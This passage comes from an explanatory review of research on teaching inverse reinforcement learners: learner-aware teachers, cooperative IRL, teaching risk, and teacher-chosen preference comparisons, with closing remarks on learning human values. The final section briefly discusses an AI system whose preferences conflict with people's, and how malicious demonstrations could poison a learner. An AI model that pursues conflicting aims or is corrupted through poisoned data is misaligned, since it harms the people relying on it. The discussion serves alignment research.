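In the main setting, the agnostic teacher's demonstrations are useless to every learner with preferences. L2 will not go to the stars, and the teacher rarely collects anything else, so L2 does not learn to collect other objects. The aware teacher directs L2 to the pluses. The aware teacher's results fall from L2 to L5 because the learners rule out more and more of the good cells. L5 avoids the areas around both stars and pluses, which leaves it little but dots, and its result of 1.30 is not far below what dots can give.

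When $C_r = 10$ and $C_c = 1$, the learner puts far more weight on matching than on its preferences, and the aware teacher loses its advantage. Between these settings, the outcome can depend on how much a learner avoids, so an agnostic teacher's success with one learner doesn't show that it will succeed with another. With $C_r = 10$ and $C_c = 5$, L2 earned 8.14 from the agnostic teacher and 8.13 from the aware one, whereas L3 earned 0.01 and 5.20.

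L1 is a useful check because, with no preferences to accommodate, the two teachers should do about equally well. When $C_r = 10$, the aware teacher trails by 0.01 to 0.03, probably because its search is imperfect. When $C_r = 1$ and $C_c = 10$, it leads, 5.93 to 5.67, probably because this learner's reward weights cannot exceed 1, which keeps its policy too random to match the optimal one. The aware teacher can account for this and show the best policy the learner can match.

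### Teachers that have to discover the preferences

An anonymous reviewer of Tschiatschek and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, thought it obvious that a teacher who knows the learner's preferences would do better than one who doesn't, and found the case of unknown preferences more interesting. That case is also the realistic one. For example, a cooking robot may not know that its pupil is vegetarian.

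Here the teacher and a hard learner interact in rounds. The teacher demonstrates a policy, the learner responds with the nearest feasible policy, and the teacher observes that policy's feature expectations. Tschiatschek and colleagues propose two ways to choose the next demonstration.

ADAWARE-VOL keeps an estimate of the learner's feasible set, which at first includes everything that any policy can achieve. It always demonstrates the best behaviour in the estimated set. If the learner responds with something else, the teacher draws a plane through the response, perpendicular to the line from the response to the demonstration, and removes the demonstration's side from its estimate. Nothing on that side can be feasible, because the feasible set is convex and the learner could have moved toward any feasible point there to come closer to the demonstration.

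In the example, the teacher first shows (10, 0) and the learner responds with (1, 0). The line between them runs along the star axis, so the teacher rules out every star count above 1. The teacher then shows the best remaining point, (1, 7.2), worth 7.48, and the learner responds with about (0.11, 7.09), worth 6.5. The new cut runs exactly along the true boundary, the edge from (1, 0) to (0, 8). The third demonstration is (0, 8), which the learner matches, earning 7.2.

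ADAWARE-VOL stops when the learner's response is within $\epsilon$ of the demonstration. If the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, the learner's reward is then within $\epsilon$ of the best feasible reward, because the algorithm's estimate of the feasible set always contains the whole set, so each demonstration earns at least as much reward as the best feasible policy.

The guarantee on the number of rounds is much weaker. If $m$ linear inequalities define the feasible set and there are $d_r$ reward features, the bound is of order $m^{d_r}$. With 20 inequalities, this is 8,000 for three reward features and about 26 billion for eight, the number in the driving simulator. Tschiatschek and colleagues get the bound by counting the faces of the feasible set and arguing that each round eliminates one. This argument is not quite right at a sharp corner, where demonstrations from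 two directions can produce the same response. They give no bound on the number of rounds for a feasible set with curved sides.

The other teacher, ADAWARE-LIN, keeps no estimate of the set. It starts from the learner's latest response $\mu^L$ and shows

$$\mu^L + \alpha\, w^*,$$

which is the same behaviour shifted in the direction that the true reward favours. It uses binary search to find the largest $\alpha$, up to a fixed maximum, for which some policy achieves these counts. If even a fixed minimum $\alpha_{\min}$ is too large, it shows the closest achievable counts.

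After the learner responds with (1, 0), ADAWARE-LIN can go as far as (5.24, 3.81). The learner then responds with (0.60, 3.23), worth 3.5, and its next two responses are worth 5.0 and 5.9. Each demonstration closes about 40% of the remaining gap to 7.2, so progress is steady, but ADAWARE-LIN needs more demonstrations than ADAWARE-VOL, which finished after three.

For ADAWARE-LIN, Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that the learner improves in every round and gets within $2\epsilon$ of its best feasible reward after a number of rounds of order

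$$\frac{D^2}{\epsilon\, \alpha_{\min}} \log \frac{D}{\epsilon},$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two achievable sets of counts. The number of features matters only through $D$, so the bound avoids the exponential growth of the other one. But the theorem assumes that the teacher can always shift by at least $\alpha_{\min}$ while the learner is more than $\epsilon$ short of its best.

That assumption is a problem when the learner's best behaviour is also at the limit of what any policy can do, as at (0, 8) in the example. There, the room for a shift shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap. The theorem then applies only if $\alpha_{\min}$ shrinks with $\epsilon$, so halving $\epsilon$ makes the bound about four times larger, but the learner in the example needs only one or two more demonstrations for each halving.

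### Results when the preferences are unknown

In these experiments, the learners had a limit of 2.5 on the discounted count of each preference feature, so they tolerated some contact with distractors. Tschiatschek and colleagues also included a conservative teacher, which assumes that every learner has all the preferences of L5. The results below are for 10 by 10 grids.

| Teacher | L1 | L2 | L3 |
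|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | 8.42 | 3.94 | 3.11 |
| Conservative | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| ADAWARE-VOL, third round | 8.04 | 7.50 | 6.16 |
| ADAWARE-VOL, end | 8.06 | 6.85 | 5.99 |
| ADAWARE-LIN, third round | 8.44 | 6.14 | 6.25 |
| ADAWARE-LIN, end | 8.44 | 7.64 | 7.22 |
| AWARE-CMDP (knows the preferences) | 8.42 | 7.62 | 7.68 |

Both adaptive teachers did far better with L2 and L3 than the agnostic teacher, which ignored preferences. The conservative teacher, which assumed more preferences than these learners had, did worst of all because it taught every learner to earn only about as much reward as dots can give.

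As in the invented example, ADAWARE-VOL was quicker with L2, but its result then got worse. Tschiatschek and colleagues attribute the decline to the learner's projection, which was only approximate in the experiments. ADAWARE-VOL depends on every response being the nearest feasible point. Suppose the learner in the example had responded to (1, 7.2) with an inaccurate (0, 5). The resulting cut would have removed (0, 8) from the teacher's estimate, and the teacher never restores what it has removed. To reduce this risk, the researchers moved each cut a tenth of the way back toward the demonstration, but that was evidently not enough. With L1, which had no preferences to discover, ADAWARE-VOL did slightly worse than the agnostic teacher.

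ADAWARE-LIN is less exposed to such errors because it uses only the latest response. It ended up matching AWARE-CMDP with L1 and L2. It was less reliable with L3, reaching 5.83 on 15 by 15 grids, compared with 7.35 for AWARE-CMDP.

Both methods also assume that the teacher sees the learner's feature expectations exactly and can give demonstrations with exactly the feature counts it wants, and a human teacher could do neither. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Tschiatschek and colleagues asked what would happen with imperfect human demonstrations, which the experiments did not test. Another objected that a small grid world is very different from cooking, driving or surgery, and that the methods need a reward that is linear in known features.

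## What do these results say about learning values from demonstrations?

In Singla's papers, the learner is often a person and the teacher may be a machine. Research on AI safety usually reverses these roles, so a person knows what matters and a machine has to work it out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls this the value alignment problem and treats it as a game in which the person may teach as well as act.

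Kamalaruban and colleagues themselves connect their work to this game. They say it offers an approximate way to generate instructive demonstrations, and they present their own method as more systematic, with guarantees. Tschiatschek and colleagues mention the game in one sentence. Neither team claims to have a method for aligning AI with human values, and Singla does not appear to have stated a view on AI alignment, so applying their results to human values is mostly an inference.

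### Why an expert might not act like one

In cooperative IRL, a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. If the human acts as though the robot were not there, the robot's best response is ordinary IRL. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the human can often do better by taking the robot into account.

In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, estimates it at 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, those two items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

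For any $\theta$, making one of each leads to a total of 51, and making two staples leads to $92(1-\theta)$. The human should therefore make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A human who ignores the robot would make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this on a navigation task with 500 random reward functions. The robot used maximum entropy IRL, a close relative of MCE-IRL. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learnt little about anywhere else. An instructive demonstration also visited a second good area. Robots that saw instructive demonstrations lost less reward when they later acted alone than robots that saw expert ones.

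The teachers in Kamalaruban and colleagues' work cannot do this, because they always follow their own optimal policy. This restriction makes their teaching somewhat less effective, but it means the learner is right to assume that the behaviour it sees is optimal.

### How people demonstrate when they mean to teach

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2016) reports two experiments on whether people depart from optimal behaviour in order to teach. Each experiment had 60 participants, and three in total were excluded for missing data. Some participants did a task for a bonus. The others had to show the task to a partner, and their bonus depended on how well the partner then did.

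In the first experiment, people had to reach one of three goals on a grid. Any path that ends at a goal identifies it, but some paths make the goal obvious earlier. On the two goals where this made a difference, people demonstrating the task took the more revealing path an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task.

The second experiment is closer to learning a reward. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose participants 2 points, and participants knew which were which. People doing the task took efficient routes, while people showing it went out of their way to step on safe coloured tiles and sometimes walked back and forth between them. Those showing the task revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those doing it. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL algorithm. Although the algorithm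 assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task, it recovered the true reward better from the showing paths.

This may depend on the task. Steps carried no penalty, so a detour over safe tiles lost no points, and the two groups won about the same number of points. The showing paths were therefore close to optimal, consistent with the algorithm's assumption. If detours lost many points, the same algorithm might infer that the demonstrator liked purple tiles.

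A robot can avoid that mistake by expecting to be taught. In an experiment in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), people succeeded more often at a cooking task when they worked with a robot that expected teaching than with one that used ordinary IRL. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both. One had picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible with both robots.

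These findings fit with those of Cakmak and Lopes. People adjust their behaviour to help a learner, but without advice most don't find the best demonstrations.

### What the learner cannot see

All of this assumes that the learner can represent what the teacher cares about. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies what happens when the learner can't. For example, a human driver may think in terms of pedestrians and right of way when teaching a car that has only distances from its sensors.

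The true reward is again linear, with $w^*$ now scaled to length 1, but the learner sees $A^L\phi(s)$ instead of $\phi(s)$, where $A^L$ is a matrix that Haug and colleagues call the learner's worldview. In the simplest case, $A^L$ just drops some of the features. Some changes in the feature counts then make no difference to anything the learner observes. These changes form the kernel of $A^L$, written $\ker A^L$. The teaching risk is

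$$\rho(A^L; w^*) = \max_{v \in \ker A^L,\ \|v\| \le 1} \langle w^*, v\rangle.$$

The teaching risk is the most that the true reward can change when the feature counts move by one unit in a direction the learner cannot see. It equals the length of the part of $w^*$ that lies in the kernel, so it is 0 if the learner sees everything that affects the true reward and 1 if it sees nothing that does.

Haug and colleagues give an example with five cells in a row, where the reward weights are proportional to (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1). The agent starts in a random cell and must move left or right at every step. The best policy is to go right and then alternate between the last two cells. Suppose the learner can see only whether it is in the middle cell. That cell has a weight of zero, so all of $w^*$ lies in the kernel and the risk is 1.

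A demonstration of the best policy is then useless, because the mirror-image policy, which goes left and alternates between the first two cells, visits the middle cell exactly as often. The learner cannot tell the two apart, even though the mirror image is the worst possible policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy earns 3.92 and the worst earns −3.92.

The teacher can make the worst outcome less bad by demonstrating suboptimal behaviour. If it alternates between the third and fourth cells, the learner may copy it or alternate between the second and third. In the long run, those two outcomes earn about 0.25 and −0.25 per step before rescaling the weights, compared with 0.75 and −0.75 after the optimal demonstration. Haug and colleagues therefore concluded that optimal behaviour is not always the best thing to demonstrate, which is also the conclusion of the later work on learners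 with preferences.

Their Theorem 1 says how much the learner can lose. If the learner matches the teacher's feature expectations to within $\epsilon$ in its own worldview, then

$$|\langle w^*, \mu(\pi^T) - \mu(\pi^L)\rangle| < \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma(A^L)} + \rho(A^L; w^*)\,\mathrm{diam}\,\mu(\Pi),$$

where $\pi^T$ and $\pi^L$ are the teacher's and learner's policies, and $\mathrm{diam}\,\mu(\Pi)$ is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. $\sigma(A^L)$ is the smallest factor by which the worldview scales a difference that lies entirely in directions the learner can see.

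The proof splits the difference between the two policies' feature expectations into a visible and an invisible part. The visible part has length at most $\epsilon/\sigma(A^L)$, and since $w^*$ has length 1, it changes the reward by no more than that. The invisible part can be as long as the diameter, and each unit of it can change the reward by up to $\rho$. Better imitation reduces only the visible part, so a learner that perfectly matches the demonstrations in the features it can see can still lose up to $\rho$ times the diameter in reward.

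### Teaching features

The teacher can remedy this by adding a feature to the learner's worldview, which might mean pointing out something for a person to watch for or installing a sensor on a robot. Haug and colleagues limit the teacher to a fixed list of teachable features, because otherwise it could finish in one step by adding the true reward itself. Their algorithm, TRGREEDY, adds the feature that reduces the risk most, lets the learner train on demonstrations, and repeats.

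In the five-cell example, the scaled weights are (−0.632, −0.316, 0, 0.316, 0.632), and their squares are 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. Once the learner can see the last cell, the squares for the cells it still can't see sum to 0.6, so the risk is $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.775$. Teaching the first cell as well reduces the sum to 0.2 and the risk to 0.447. If the teacher had started with the fourth cell instead, the risk would have fallen only to 0.949.

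The example also shows that the risk can be high even when the learner loses nothing. The best policy visits the last cell more often than any other policy does, so a learner that can see that cell must behave optimally to match the demonstration. The risk is still 0.775 because its definition covers every invisible direction, including many in which no policy could move.

Experiments by Haug and colleagues suggest the same thing. They divided a 20 by 20 grid into 100 blocks, each with its own feature and a random reward, and gave learners random worldviews of between 1 and 100 dimensions. Learners with a low risk did reliably well. Results varied more among learners with a higher risk, but many of them still did well, especially when later rewards counted for nearly as much as early ones, because a learner then needed to know about only one good place, even a distant one.

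A random worldview has to be nearly complete before the risk gets small. On average, the square of the risk equals the fraction of dimensions that are missing, so a learner that sees 75 random dimensions out of 100 still has a risk of about 0.5. Choosing features carefully should therefore help, and in 100 experiments with 70 teachable features each, TRGREEDY did much better than adding features at random. It did slightly worse than a method that simulates the learner's training with each remaining feature and picks the best, but that method is far slower and requires knowledge of the learner's algorithm. On smaller grids with a few very good cells and a few obstacles, TRGREEDY usually taught one of those first.

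Feature teaching would also have helped in the driving experiment with police, where BBOXTEACHER got stuck on one type of road. A teacher that knew the learner's worldview could have seen the problem before giving any demonstrations and taught "police in the carpool lane" as a feature first.

### What one environment cannot reveal

A learner with a complete worldview may still fail to learn the reward if two features always occur together in the environment. Suppose that in one town, every street has either one school and one speed bump or neither. Any route then passes as many schools as bumps, so only the sum of the two weights affects which route is best. No demonstration there could distinguish weights of −5 for schools and −1 for bumps from weights of −1 and −5. In a town with schools on some streets and bumps on others, a car using the second pair would drive past schools to avoid bumps.

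Larian and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can remain after any amount of feedback from a single environment. To construct the wrong reward, they start with a difference between two trajectories' feature counts that is possible in the second environment but isn't a combination of differences from the first. They then take the part of it that is perpendicular to all the differences from the first environment and add a large enough multiple of that part to the true weights. This leaves every comparison in the first environment unchanged but reverses at least one in the second.

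The geometry is much like that of teaching risk, where a learner with an incomplete worldview can fail in the environment where it was taught. In Larian and colleagues' case, however, the wrong reward ranks every trajectory in the first environment correctly, so no test there would reveal the error. It does harm only after the learner moves to a different environment.

Larian and colleagues cite the papers by Haug, Kamalaruban, Tschiatschek and their colleagues as examples of work that uses a single environment and relies mainly on demonstrations. This is fair, although Haug and colleagues also teach features. Larian and colleagues also explain why demonstrations do best when the feedback budget is small, but comparisons do better when feedback is unlimited. A demonstration shows that one trajectory is at least as good as every alternative from the same start, which is a lot of information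 for one query. But comparisons can rank two bad options against each other, which demonstrations never do.

This matters for learning values because a machine will sometimes face situations where the best option is unavailable. For example, a driver who always finds a clear lane never shows whether they consider hitting a stone worse than driving on grass.

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT, their method for choosing environments and feedback, in grid worlds and in a world with lava. Over 10 random seeds, the results in the lava world were similar to those in the grid worlds, with almost no loss of reward on unseen layouts. Demonstrations required 5.5 layouts on average, and emergency stops required 12. In both worlds the reward was linear in known features and the feedback contained no errors, so these results provide little evidence about learning from noisy human teachers.

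### Who should choose the questions?

Comparisons are already a common way to teach machines what people want. In most methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, the person says which of two options is better but does not choose the options. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) let the teacher choose the pairs in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, which they posted in August 2026 ahead of a conference.

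A learner doesn't know the answer to its own question, so it can gain at most one bit from it on average, enough to halve the remaining possibilities. A teacher who knows the answer can pick a question whose answer rules out more than half. In simulations with 20 features, reaching a given level of accuracy took about 32 rounds when the learner chose the questions and about 16 when a fully informed teacher did.

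The teacher's advantage depends on knowing what the learner already knows. When Mirenzi and Admoni had four teachers take turns without seeing each other's lessons, the learner needed about 22 rounds, because the teachers repeated things it had already learnt. The learner needed only about 19 when it began each teacher's turn by showing a pair of its own, chosen to correct that teacher's mistaken estimate of it. Zayanov and colleagues had found that a teacher with a bad estimate of the learner could be slower than a random one. In Mirenzi and Admoni's experiment, teachers with outdated estimates were still faster than a learner choosing its own questions.

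Mirenzi and Admoni also ran a study in which 101 people taught a simulated robot to set a table, taking turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot's corrective pairs improved what it had learnt by the end, but the effects were small, at most 0.3 standard deviations. The analysis did not compare human teachers with a learner that chooses its own questions, so the halving in the number of rounds comes from tests with simulated teachers.

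### How much carries over to human values

The biggest obstacle is that this work assumes the teacher already knows what the learner should learn. OMNITEACHER, BBOXTEACHER, TRGREEDY and HSCOT all need the true reward. Yengera and colleagues' teacher needs only a policy, but it must be a good one. Ho and colleagues told their participants which tiles were safe, and Mirenzi and Admoni gave theirs a picture of the correctly set table. We lack this knowledge for human values. People may act well in familiar situations, but they often can't write down what they care about, and may not know what the best action would be in a new situation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if designers could characterise the correct reward, they could program it in.

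The algorithms for choosing demonstrations are therefore hard to apply to human values. The negative results apply more readily because they hold even for a teacher who knows the reward perfectly. If such a teacher cannot use demonstrations to convey a value that the learner has no feature for, or that the environment never separates from another, a teacher who knows less cannot either. But calculating the teaching risk for human values requires the true weights, and someone would still have to list the teachable features.

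The learner-aware methods raise a different concern. Tschiatschek and colleagues treat the learner's preferences as fixed, so the teacher cannot change them and instead looks for the best behaviour they allow. It is right to treat a vegetarian's preferences this way, but the approach is less reassuring for an AI system whose preferences conflict with what people want, since the teacher would settle for whatever the system was willing to do. Cooperative IRL avoids the issue by assuming that the robot has no aims apart from the human's reward and lacks only information.

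Kamalaruban and colleagues point out in their conclusion that fast teaching also carries a risk. If an MCE-IRL learner can learn the right reward from a few well-chosen demonstrations, it might also learn a wrong one from a few malicious ones. Kamalaruban and colleagues suggest that their convergence theorem shows the learner is brittle against poisoned training data, and they call for more robust versions.

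They did not test an attack, and because the theorem requires almost ideal demonstrations, it is weak evidence about how quickly one would work. But an attacker might meet that requirement more easily than an honest teacher, because the teacher has to follow its own optimal policy, while an attacker could fake any behaviour the environment allows. The group's publication list at MPI-SWS includes several later papers on poisoning attacks, such as *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020), but judging by their titles, they concern agents that learn from rewards, not from demonstrations.
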